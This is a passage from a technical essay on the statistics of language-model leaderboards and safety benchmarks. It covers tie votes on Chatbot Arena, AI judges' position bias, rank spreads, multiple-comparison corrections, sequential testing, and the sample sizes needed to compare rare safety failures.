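The first row comes from Chen and colleagues and the second from *DIAL* (2026), a study of AI judges. *TODO* (2024), which adapts preference training to ties, reports that 29.4% of the older conversations are tied, so it must have counted both ordinary ties and rejections of both answers. Rejections made up nearly two thirds of the combined total in that set. The 30 to 40% that Tang and colleagues report also fits the combined rate.

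The 20.4% tie rate in the dataset of Ameli and colleagues very probably excludes votes of "both are bad". Arena's public log has 1,670,250 votes after Arena thinned out repeated prompts. Chen and colleagues found that, with repeated prompts removed, 17.7% of votes on unchanging models were "both are bad". Subtracting that share from the public log leaves about 1,375,000 votes, which closely matches the 1,374,996 that Ameli and colleagues analyzed.

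If this reconstruction is right, about 40% of the votes that the thinning removed were plain ties, compared with 17% of those it kept. Heavily repeated prompts probably include greetings and stock questions, so the difference supports the easy-prompt explanation without relying on GPT-4.1's ratings.

Counting plain ties and "both are bad" votes together partly hides the effect of difficulty, because easy prompts produce more plain ties but fewer "both are bad" votes. On easy, single-turn English prompts, 14.7% of votes were "both are bad", against 17.2% for English prompts in general. If Tang and colleagues combined the two, as their totals suggest, their ratio of 1.37 probably understates how much more often voters call two good answers equal on very easy prompts. The two effects may also cancel out on harder prompts, which would help explain why the other difficulty ratings made no difference.

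### Two bad answers need not be equally bad

In Chen and colleagues' description, a voter chooses "both are bad" if even the better answer falls below the lowest quality they will accept. One answer may be nearly good enough and the other useless, but the vote doesn't record the difference.

That threshold appears to have risen. Chen and colleagues followed 2,231 pairs of models whose versions did not change, and for a given pair the "both are bad" share of votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share of plain ties stayed flat, so the extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner. In fourteen pairs with at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024, the "both are bad" share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

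The models were the same, so the cause has to be the voters, the prompts or the website. Most of the trend remained after controlling for prompt content and changes to the site. There was also a trend of 1.90 points a month among votes from the same network address, which was used as a proxy for a single voter. Chen and colleagues think that people came to expect more as better chatbots appeared, though they cannot distinguish higher standards from closer reading.

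Carelessness is a less likely explanation. If voters had begun to choose at random, the stronger model's share of the votes that expressed a preference would have moved towards one half. In 2024 that share showed no trend, while rejections rose by 1.91 points a month. This suggests that the share of careless voters was not growing quickly, although it does not show how many voters are careless at any given time.

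The trend can distort ratings that count every tie as half a win. Suppose plain ties stay at 19% and votes for one chatbot or the other keep splitting 60 to 40. When rejections rise from 15.5% to 23.3%, the stronger chatbot's lead shrinks from about 46 Elo points to 40, although neither chatbot has changed. An arena can avoid this by excluding rejections from the strength ratings and reporting them separately.

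### Ties from AI judges

AI judges use the tie option at very different rates from people and from each other. *DIAL* compared human labels with the verdicts of 21 AI judges on three datasets, including MT-Bench, a fixed set of test conversations, and PandaLM, a set of human-rated comparisons.

| Dataset | Human ties | Human "both bad" | AI judges' ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 10.5% | 19.3% | 6.6% |
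| MT-Bench | 29.8% | – | 6.7% |
| PandaLM | 10.9% | – | 11.1% |

On the first two datasets, the AI judges picked a winner on many comparisons where people would not. A 22nd judge, the small model StableLM 2 12B, called ties on more than half of the comparisons in every dataset, and *DIAL* excluded it.

*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much instructions affect how often a model calls a tie. Twelve language models compared pairs of arguments on logic, rhetoric and dialectic. People had called 14 to 18% of these pairs ties, but Mistral-7B, a small model, called 92% ties when told to reason step by step. When the prompt included worked examples, the models that had overused ties stopped doing so, but then favored one argument more strongly. Larger models called fewer ties and chose the first option more often than the second. A low tie rate may therefore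 reflect a preference for one position rather than better judgment of quality.

A common defense against position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and record a tie if the verdict flips. These ties depend on the judge as much as on the answers. Suppose a judge picks A's answer 70% of the time when it comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second, and the two verdicts are independent. A then wins both rounds on 35% of prompts, B wins both on 15%, and the other 50% are ties. A judge that always picked the first answer would produce only ties, however much the answers differed in quality.

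Dropping these ties exaggerates A's lead. The consistent verdicts split 70 to 30 in A's favor, a lead of 147 Elo points, but the judge picked A in only 60% of all rounds, a lead of 70 points. Counting each flipped verdict as half a win gives exactly 60%, because it is the same as averaging the two rounds. The half-win rule therefore suits ties from flipped verdicts, though this doesn't show whether it suits ties in human votes.

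### What happens without a tie button?

Psychologists and food scientists faced the same problem in taste tests and other comparisons. People differ in how readily they report no preference, so the share reporting none partly reflects their willingness to guess. A forced choice removes that difference because everyone has to pick, and the strength of a preference appears in how unevenly the choices split. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone set out a theory of such comparisons in 1927. Choosing the better of two answers also requires no fixed standard for a good enough answer, which may be why relative judgments on Arena stayed stable in 2024 while absolute ones became harsher.

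Whether forcing voters to choose gives stronger evidence depends on why they call a tie. In the earlier example of 1,000 votes, A won 360, B won 240 and 400 were ties, which gives a z of 4.9. If the 400 voters had no preference and chose at random, the expected result would be 560 to 440, and z would fall to 3.8. If they favoured A by 60 to 40, as the other voters did, the expected result would be 600 to 400, and z would rise to 6.3. Forcing a choice strengthens the evidence for A if more than about 54% of the 400 would choose A, so a slight preference is enough.

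*DSArena* requires users to compare two complete data analyses and choose A or B. The site assigns the two positions at random, so if undecided users click on the left, their votes add noise without favoring either model. Undecided users may also choose based on something minor, such as speed. Voters can give "Faster" as a reason, but a model that wins only because of its speed may be no better at the analysis.

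A forced choice also doesn't show how much people care about the difference. A 60-to-40 split could mean that everyone saw a real difference but disagreed about which answer was better, or that most people were guessing. Chen and colleagues suggest asking two questions about every comparison: which answer is better, and whether the answers are acceptable. The second question would distinguish two good answers from two bad ones. Also asking whether the difference matters to the user would recover the information that a plain tie now provides.

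## Which leaderboard rankings does the evidence support?

A model's leaderboard rank depends on the differences between its score and every other model's, so uncertainty about those differences makes the rank uncertain.

### Ranks and rank spreads on Arena

Arena gives each model a raw rank, which is the position of its score, and a rank spread. No two models share a raw rank. LMArena defined the two ends of the spread by counting confidence intervals:

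best rank = 1 + the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval

worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval

On November 18, 2026, the top of Arena's text leaderboard was as follows. The words in brackets are effort settings.

| Rank | Model | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
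| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Muse Wonder (Max) | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3–10 |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1503 ± 3 | 84,375 | 3–11 |

Carbon's interval runs from 1516 to 1536. No other interval lies entirely above it, and two others extend above 1516, so its rank spread is 1–3. Claude Opus 5.5's interval ends at 1513, below the intervals of both Gemini models, so the best rank it could have is third.

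The evidence does not establish which model ranks first. Carbon leads Argon by 4 points, but if the errors in the two scores are independent, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −7 to +15. Much of that width is due to Carbon having only a fifth as many votes as Argon.

The site used to show only the best rank, which favored models with few votes because their intervals are wide. In an extreme case from LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), a December table with 52,096 votes, the leading model had 179 votes, an interval of ±47 points and a rank spread of 1–38. The spreads of all top ten models began at 1, so the old display would have ranked all ten first.

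Arena also publishes a version of the November list that excludes tied votes. This removes about a quarter of the leading models' votes, moves the scores further apart and widens the intervals. Argon's lead over Muse Wonder grows from 11 points to 14, while z falls from about 2.8 to 2.6. As in the earlier examples, the treatment of ties changes the size of the lead much more than the strength of the evidence.

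### Why overlap is not a test

Two models' scores can differ significantly at the 5% level even when their 95% intervals overlap. Suppose the models score 1500 ± 6 and 1491 ± 6, so their intervals overlap between 1494 and 1497. Each standard error is 6/1.96, or about 3.1 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is about 4.3 points, so the 9-point gap has a z of about 2.1 and a p-value of about 0.04.

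If the two intervals extend h₁ and h₂ points either side of the scores, they separate only when the gap between the scores exceeds h₁ + h₂. The gap is significant when it exceeds √(h₁² + h₂²), which is a lower threshold. With two intervals of ±6, the thresholds are 12 and 8.5 points. For intervals of equal width, requiring them to separate is the same as requiring a z of 2.77, or a p-value below 0.006. A leaderboard would have to draw 83% intervals for overlap to agree with the usual 5% test.

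Arena counts models with overlapping rank spreads as tied, which is an even looser standard. Argon's spread is 1–3 and Claude Opus 4.6's is 3–11, so the two count as tied. But their intervals are 11 points apart, and their 19-point score gap has a z of about 6.4. Each model could rank third under some combination of true scores, but no combination within the intervals puts Opus 4.6 ahead of Argon.

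These z-values assume that the errors in the scores are independent, which is only roughly true of a Bradley-Terry fit. An error in the estimated strength of a shared opponent moves both models' scores in the same direction, so it largely cancels in the gap between them. Votes between the two models push their scores in opposite directions.

Requiring that intervals not overlap is too strict a test for a single pair of models, but it can be too lenient for a long list. Twenty equally good models with equal error bars form 190 pairs, and on average about one pair would have non-overlapping intervals by chance. A rank spread is therefore not a 95% confidence interval for a model's rank.

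A pairwise interval would deal with the first problem. The analyst bootstraps the votes, refits the ratings for each resample, and takes the middle 95% of the differences between the two models' ratings. This interval accounts for any correlation between the ratings.

Simultaneous intervals deal with the second problem by covering all the gaps at once. In each redraw, the analyst divides the error in every gap by its standard error and notes the largest result. The 95th percentile of these maxima then replaces 1.96 as the multiplier. A model's best rank is 1 plus the number of models that are clearly better by this standard, and its worst rank is the total number of models minus the number that are clearly worse. In about 95% of repetitions, every model's range would contain its true rank.

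### One error bar per model

The uncertainty in the gap between two models' benchmark scores depends on how often the models disagree, so no error bar for a single model can express it. Wang raises this objection to leaderboards that compute each model's error bar from a paired comparison with one fixed baseline. Suppose two near-copies, B and B′, each differ from the baseline on 20% of 1,000 items but from each other on only 2%. If the gaps are small, the standard error is about 1.4 points for either model's gap to the baseline and about 0.45 points for the gap between B and B′. A reader relying on the baseline error bars would miss a real difference between the copies.

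Wang adds that such surprises almost never occur in practice, because the total noise in a paired comparison is usually close to the level predicted from the models' accuracy. One typical error bar per benchmark is therefore a reasonable guide for unrelated models, but Kotawala's data show that it works poorly near the top of leaderboards where several entries are modified versions of one model.

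### Forty pairs and nine pairs of neighbors

Kotawala reanalyzed results from two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. He asked whether each benchmark was large enough to detect a gap as big as the one it displayed. His measure is the **resolution ratio**:

q = N/N*

N is the number of items in the benchmark, and N* is the number needed for 80% power if the true gap equals the displayed one. He calls a gap resolved if the ratio q = N/N* is at least 1. By the earlier sample-size formula, q equals (z/2.80)², so a gap is resolved when z is at least 2.80.

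Significance requires a z of only 1.96, at which q is 0.49. The stricter threshold comes from requiring 80% power. An unresolved gap is one that a benchmark of that size would too often miss, but it can still be good evidence about which model is better.

The first results cover the five open models and four benchmarks described earlier. Of the 40 pairs, 11 were unresolved: all seven with gaps of up to 2 points and four of the ten with gaps between 2 and 5 points. All 23 pairs with larger gaps were resolved.

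The second set covers the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions. The next table compares models adjacent in the ranking. The z-values follow from Kotawala's counts, and those in the last column also allow for clustering by subject.

| Ranks | Only the higher passes | Only the lower passes | Gap (points) | z | z with subjects as clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
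| 1 and 2 | 253 | 111 | 1.18 | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| 2 and 3 | 284 | 76 | 1.73 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 3 and 4 | 32 | 20 | 0.10 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 4 and 5 | 1,871 | 1,076 | 6.61 | 14.6 | 2.6 |
| 5 and 6 | 1,680 | 1,454 | 1.88 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 6 and 7 | 1,449 | 1,439 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 7 and 8 | 352 | 242 | 0.91 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 and 9 | 787 | 684 | 0.86 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 9 and 10 | 1,227 | 1,200 | 0.22 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

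Without clustering, four of the nine pairs are below 2.80. One of them, ranks 8 and 9, has a p-value of 0.007, so the usual test leaves only three pairs in doubt.

The table also supports Wang's objection. The gap between ranks 7 and 8 is nearly the same as the gap between ranks 8 and 9, but the evidence for the first is much stronger because the models at ranks 7 and 8 disagree on far fewer items. Wang's rule of thumb predicts about 2,850 discordant items for ranks 6 and 7, close to the actual 2,888. It predicts about 2,530 for ranks 3 and 4, but those two models are closely related and disagree on only 52.

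Allowing for clusters raises the number of unresolved pairs from four to six. MMLU-Pro has 14 subjects with an average of 859 questions each, so even a weak tendency for one model to do better in particular subjects produces a large design effect. For ranks 4 and 5, the design effect is 31.5, which reduces z from 14.6 to 2.6 even though the gap between the two models is more than 6 points.

This correction treats the 14 subjects as a sample and estimates how well a lead would carry over to other subjects. Readers who care only about these subjects, in these proportions, can use the uncorrected column.

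Fourteen clusters are also few for estimating a design effect, but when Kotawala redrew the subjects 1,000 times, five or six pairs were unresolved in all but one redraw. The definition of a cluster mattered more. Splitting each subject in half left five pairs unresolved, while grouping the questions into four levels of difficulty left all nine unresolved. He presents the clustered result as a sensitivity analysis, which seems appropriate.

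The models on both leaderboards are now old. Kotawala also tested four newer ones, including GPT-5.5, on a random sample of 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions. After he dropped every question on which any model's run had failed, 1,350 remained. Of the three pairs of models adjacent in the ranking, one was unresolved, with a gap of 2.8 points.

Kotawala's paper wrongly calls the sample-size formula in Miller's paper unpaired. The formula subtracts the covariance between the two models' scores, and Miller introduces it with the words "We assume a paired analysis". Kotawala reports that his method needs fewer items than Miller's formula, by a median factor of 2.15, but this is the reduction from using a paired test instead of an unpaired one, as reported earlier, and not an improvement on Miller.

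### Many comparisons at once

If ten models were equally good and an analyst tested all 45 pairs at the 5% level, about two pairs would differ significantly on average. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions, and at least one of the six pairs differed significantly in 19% of runs. The figure would be 26% if the six tests were independent, but they aren't, because some pairs share a model.

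Three standard corrections reduce this risk. The p-values for the nine pairs of neighboring models on MMLU-Pro, computed without clustering, show how the corrections differ. Five are below 0.0001, two are 0.0072 and 0.096, and two are above 0.5.

- **Bonferroni** divides the 5% level by the number of tests. Each p-value must be at most 0.05/9, or 0.0056, so five pairs pass. The chance of any false positive stays at or below 5%.
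- **Holm** compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8, and so on, and stops at the first failure. The sixth has to meet only 0.05/4, or 0.0125, so six pairs pass. The guarantee is the same as Bonferroni's.
- **Benjamini-Hochberg** controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported differences that are false. It finds the largest p-value that is no greater than its position in the order times 0.05/9, and accepts that one and all smaller ones. The limit is 0.033 for the sixth and 0.039 for the seventh, so again six pairs pass.

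Holm's correction never yields fewer significant differences than Bonferroni's, so it is the better choice once the data have been collected. Bonferroni's is easier to use for planning, because its threshold is known in advance. Controlling the false discovery rate suits long lists where a few errors are tolerable, although the standard guarantee requires independent tests or a particular kind of positive dependence.

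The analyst must also decide which tests to correct for together. Ten ranked models form nine neighboring pairs, but the data determined which models became neighbors. Correcting for all 45 possible pairs avoids that problem, and the same five pairs still pass Bonferroni here. Arena's full text list had 427 models on November 22, 2026, which makes 90,951 pairs, and the Bonferroni threshold would be a z of about 5.0. A buyer who chose two models in advance and compares only those needs no correction.

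When Kotawala added the Bonferroni correction to his requirement of 80% power, the number of items needed for the 40 pairs roughly doubled and the unresolved pairs rose from 11 to 14. On MMLU-Pro, the number of unresolved pairs stayed at four.

Mandujano Reyes proposes analyzing all the models together. His August 2026 paper uses a mixed model, which describes each score as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + question effect + remaining noise

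For clustered items, the sum also includes an effect for each cluster. The question effects serve the same purpose as pairing, because they absorb the difficulty that the models share. An overall test first checks whether the models differ at all. If it finds a difference, pairwise tests follow, corrected for multiple comparisons.

He applied the method to six small open models, which scored between 23.8% and 29.1% on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. The overall test gave a p-value of 0.0005, compared with 0.013 when he ignored which question each score came from. Of the 15 pairs, five differed significantly in uncorrected paired tests, and three remained significant after either Bonferroni or Holm correction. Two of those three were also significant in the mixed model, which is also a defensible method. The third narrowly missed, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a limit of 0.0033.

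The mixed model assumes the same amount of remaining noise for every pair, a weakness Wang describes, so every gap in this data set gets a standard error of about 1.3 points. For the MMLU-Pro neighbors in Kotawala's table, the paired standard errors range from 0.06 to 0.47 points. Using one value for every pair would hide real differences between near-copies and overstate the evidence for some unrelated pairs. When the list includes related models, separate paired tests with Holm's correction are safer.

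### Rankings that change every day

Public leaderboards collect data continuously. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records eight models joining its search leaderboard on October 13. On the text leaderboard, Gemini 4 Neon was outside the top six on November 18 and third on November 22.

Testing for significance repeatedly as the data come in raises the chance of a false positive. A single test finds a significant gap between two equally good models 5% of the time. With tests at ten evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one significant result is about 19%, and with unlimited testing it approaches certainty.

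Kotawala's solution works like a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and bets at even odds on which model will win the next discordant item. Ties leave the gambler's total unchanged. If the models are equally good, the game is fair, and the chance of ever holding $20 is at most one in 20, however long the game goes on. An analyst who declares a difference only when the total reaches $20 can therefore check at any time and keep the false-positive rate at or below 5%.

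The gambler has to decide how much to bet without knowing how often A wins. Kotawala's version splits the dollar equally among 98 strategies, one for each winning probability θ from 1% to 99% except 50%. After b wins for A and c for B, each initial dollar in a strategy has become

(2θ)ᵇ × (2(1 − θ))ᶜ

and the total stake is the average over the strategies. In the table of 1,000 items, A's lead of 40 to 20 turns $1 into about $4.60, well short of $20, although the ordinary p-value is 0.01. A would have needed a split of 42 to 18. In Kotawala's simulations, tests of this kind took about twice as many items on average as a single test planned in advance.

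By his count, continuous monitoring leaves five of the nine MMLU-Pro pairs unresolved instead of four. The additional pair is ranks 5 and 6, whose data he says fail to cross the stricter threshold. But with that pair's counts of 1,680 to 1,454, a $1 stake grows to about $80, well above the $20 threshold. The pair misses the target of 80% power, but the evidence that the higher-ranked model is better still holds under continuous monitoring. For ranks 8 and 9, the stake reaches only about $1.20, so the evidence for that lead does not hold.

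### When two votes decide first place

Statistical tests measure how much a ranking might vary if someone collected the data again. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for the fewest existing votes that one would have to delete to change the leader. In a Chatbot Arena data set of 57,477 human votes, deleting two was enough.

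Trying every possible set of deletions would take far too long, so the researchers estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and refitted the ratings. The refit confirms every reported change, but the search can miss smaller sets of votes whose deletion would also change the ranking.

The two votes that decided first place were both losses by one GPT-4 preview model to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets move a Bradley-Terry rating more than other results do, because the ratings implied an almost certain win. Removing the two votes put that preview ahead of the other GPT-4 preview, which had been first.

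| Data | Votes or games | Deletions that change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

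The Chatbot Arena result is less alarming than it sounds, because if two votes can reverse a lead, the two models were practically level. A confidence interval for the gap would have shown this too. Basketball rankings are almost as sensitive, so the problem is not limited to rankings based on careless votes.

Losing votes at random does much less harm. When Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575 at a time, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. On every other data set they tested, the leader stayed first in all 100.

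Interval-based ranks are also sensitive to a few votes. The researchers repeated the analysis with the site's older interval-based ranks, which allow several models to share first place. Deleting 29 of the same 57,477 votes was enough to bring another model into the leading group. Under any rule with a cut-off, a few votes can move a model that is close to the cut-off across it.

A lead can also be significant and still depend on a small share of the items. In the table of 1,000 items, A's lead has a z of 2.6, but deleting 21 of A's 40 wins, or 2.1% of the items, puts B ahead. With a million items and the same discordance rate and z, A would lead by about 630 items, so deleting about 0.06% of the items could reverse the lead. When the discordance rate and z are fixed, the share needed to reverse a lead is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items.

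Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's ranking is more robust because of its expert judges and carefully written questions. But MT-Bench also has far fewer votes and only six models, with a wide gap at the top, and those differences could explain much of the result.

The test is useful as a warning that first place is effectively shared and as a way to find votes to check for manipulation. An arena should not use it to delete upsets, because removing votes based on their outcome would bias the ratings, and an unusual preference may be sincere.

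### Results that fit no single order

All these methods assume that the models have one true order. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026) studies AI judges whose verdicts sometimes fit no single order. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It may also rate A and B as tied, and B and C as tied, but prefer A to C.

The second pattern need not be a mistake. If a judge notices only differences above a certain size, the judge can call two small differences ties but still notice their sum. The same happens with confidence intervals, so we cannot always divide a leaderboard's models into groups of equals.

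Cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are a more serious problem because Bradley-Terry ratings put all the models in a single order. The researchers reword each prompt several times, have the judge compare all the models on each version, and discard the versions that produce too many cycles before they compute the ranking. This makes the remaining verdicts more consistent, but it could also remove prompts on which the models really do have different strengths. For a user with such prompts, the direct results between two models are more informative than their ranks.

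## What can a safety test show when nearly every item comes out the same?

Many safety tests consist of harmful requests, and a model passes an item by refusing. Most current models refuse most plainly harmful requests, so two models tie on nearly every item. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) collected results on six safety benchmarks. One of these, Anthropic Red Team, was a set of 1,000 prompts from people's attempts to provoke harmful answers. On it, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, so any two of those 67 can differ on at most 10% of the items.

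Some safety benchmarks are harder. None of the 82 models tested on AIR-Bench 2024, whose prompts cover 314 categories of risk, scored above 95%. But the most serious failures are often the rarest, so testing two models for them means comparing two counts close to zero.

### No failures in 300 trials

If a model fails a share p of requests, the chance that it passes n independent requests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the **rule of three**. After 300 requests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still 1%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 discussion by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who warned doctors against assuming there is no risk when no events have been observed.

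The exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) bound rises to about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the lower end of the exact interval is always zero when there are no failures. The data are then consistent with both a model that never fails and one that fails at the upper bound.

The next table uses calculations from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The last three columns give the chance that a model with the stated failure rate passes every prompt.

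| Prompts, all passed | 95% upper bound | Failure rate 1% | Failure rate 0.1% | Failure rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 8.1% | 77.9% | 97.5% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | below 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A run with no failures is good evidence against a failure rate of 1% but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01%. Such a run is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. The paper concludes that current benchmarks are large enough to test for common kinds of failure but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

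The rule of three also helps when two models agree on every item, which makes the usual interval for the gap run from 0 to 0. If the models agree on all 300 items, they probably disagree on no more than 1% of similar items, so the gap is at most 1 point in either direction.

### Telling 1% from 0.5%

Suppose one model fails 1% of harmful requests and another fails 0.5%. The second model is twice as safe, but the gap is only half a percentage point. If each model answers its own items, the variance of the gap per item is 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995, or 0.0149. The usual formula for 80% power then gives

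N = 7.85 × 0.0149/0.005² ≈ 4,670 items per model

Pairing can reduce this number, but only if the models tend to fail the same items:

| Share of the safer model's failures that the other model also fails | Discordance rate | Items for 80% power | Expected discordant items |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50% | 1,560 | 8 |
| Half | 1.00% | 3,130 | 31 |
| Only as many as chance would produce | 1.49% | 4,670 | 70 |

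The first row is the best case, but it relies on very few discordant items, so we should check it with the exact test, which needs at least six discordant items, all in the same direction. A test with 1,560 items produces 7.8 discordant items on average, and six or more about 79% of the time. Reaching 80% power takes about 1,580 items, so the formula is accurate here. The result is fragile, though, because if the safer model fails just one item that the other passes, the exact test needs nine discordant items instead of six.

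Existing benchmarks are much smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates the chance that a one-sided test with separate items would detect a drop from 1% to 0.5%. That chance is 22.6% for AdvBench (520 prompts), 18.7% for HarmBench (400 harmful requests) and 59.3% for the largest of the eight suites (2,100 questions). With pairing, AdvBench would yield an average of 2.6 discordant items even in the best case, and the exact test would detect the difference only about 5% of the time.

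Kaplan works through a similar case, a rise in misaligned answers from 0.4% to 0.9% after further training. Detecting it takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. In his data, the correlation between paraphrases of the same question multiplied the variance by up to three, which would raise the number needed to about 12,000. He adds that one influential test of misalignment, by Betley and colleagues, has only eight questions, no matter how many replies researchers collect for each.

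### "No significant difference" is not "no worse"

Developers often want to show that a change has done no harm. But if they compare the old and new versions on 520 harmful requests, they will most likely find no significant difference even if the failure rate has doubled from 0.5% to 1%, so that result doesn't show that safety is unchanged.

An **equivalence test** puts the burden of proof on the claim of no difference. Before the test, the evaluator declares a margin m, the largest gap that would be too small to matter. The evaluator then tests two hypotheses, that the new model is worse by at least m and that it is better by at least m, and claims equivalence only if both are rejected. With each test at the 5% level, this is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the gap to lie between −m and +m. The interval is 90% because each test leaves out 5% on one side.

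A **non-inferiority test** uses only the first hypothesis. It supports the claim that the new model is not worse by m or more. This is usually the right test for a safety update, because it isn't a problem if the new model is safer than expected.

Ties narrow the interval, which helps with both tests. Suppose two models take 1,000 items and each passes 10 that the other fails. The gap is zero and its standard error is √(0.02/1,000), or 0.45 points, so the 90% interval is ±0.7 points. If each instead passes 100 that the other fails, the gap is still zero but the interval is ±2.3 points. A significance test gives a p-value of 1 in both cases. With a margin of 1 point, only the first result shows equivalence.

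If the true gap is zero, a non-inferiority test with 80% power needs

N = (1.645 + 0.84)² × d/m² ≈ 6.2 × d/m²

where d is the discordance rate. An equivalence test has to succeed on both sides, so 1.28 replaces 0.84 and the multiplier rises to about 8.6. Singh uses the smaller multiplier for equivalence. His tables list 1,855 items for a margin of 2 points at the typical 12% discordance rate of compressed models. That number gives 80% power for non-inferiority but only 60% for equivalence, which needs about 2,570 items. Both formulas also assume a true gap of exactly zero. If the new model is really 1 point worse and the margin is 2 points, only 1 point of room remains, and a non-inferiority test needs about four times as many items.

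The margin also has to suit the failure rate. A margin of 2 points may be reasonable for a mathematics test, but if the old model fails on 1% of harmful requests, that margin would allow a new model that fails on almost 3%. With a margin of half a point and a discordance rate of 1%, showing non-inferiority takes about 2,470 items. Margins are seldom stated, and none of the 16 claims that Singh audited declared one in advance.

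Gringras (2026) did so in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, which tested six models on benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a task into several steps or model calls. The experiment produced 60,112 scored answers, and the margin was 2 points. Two of the scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. This drop was significantly different from zero but within the margin, so these scaffolds probably had an effect, and it was small.

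The third scaffold lowered the average by 7.3 points, but models reacted in opposite ways. On the same sycophancy questions, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. An average over models can therefore stay nearly the same while individual models' scores change a lot. Switching the same questions from multiple choice to open answers, which also changed how they were scored, raised the score by 4.8 points on the bias benchmark and 19.6 points on the sycophancy benchmark, both well beyond the margin.

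Researchers sometimes calculate a margin after seeing the data by finding the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls these ranges "exclusion bounds". They show which effects the data rule out, but do not establish that the remaining effects are too small to matter. For this reason, the paper treats one of its results, with a bound of 0.43 standard deviations, as inconclusive.

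### What laboratories report

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* looked for sample sizes in nine publicly available safety documents on leading models. Only one result came with the exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the documents described how strongly related the trials were.

Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 shows why it matters whether a safety test counts prompts or replies. Anthropic sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts, and on four prompts the model gave a reply that was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. If the prompts are independent, the exact 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. The card does not give the number of harmful replies, so a reader cannot estimate how often a user would receive one.

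The more recent system card for Claude Opus 4.6 also makes an equivalence claim, describing the model's rate of misaligned behavior as "comparably low" to that of its predecessor. Readers need a margin and an interval to judge such a claim.

Some academic safety studies do state the smallest difference they can detect. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which measures how often computer-using agents disclose private information, gives 11.7 percentage points for 117 cases at 80% power. That figure is too low because it again allows for the noise in only one of the two rates. With 117 separate cases for each agent, the smallest detectable difference is about 16 points. Either threshold is small enough for the large effects in that study, but too large for comparing failure rates near 1%.

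### When the judge makes mistakes

People cannot easily label thousands of answers, so an AI judge often decides which ones are failures. Its errors matter more when failures are rare. Let TPR be the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. The judged failure rate is then

judged rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate

Suppose the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers. A model with a true failure rate of 1% is then flagged on 2.88% of items, and a model with a true rate of 0.5% is flagged on 2.44%. More than two thirds of the first model's flags are false alarms. Because the gap is slightly smaller and the noise is greater, an unpaired comparison needs about 21,000 items per model instead of 4,670.

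An LLM judge can also change its verdict when it judges the same item again. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives 5% as a typical rate of such changes for Claude and Gemini, which is five times a failure rate of 1%.

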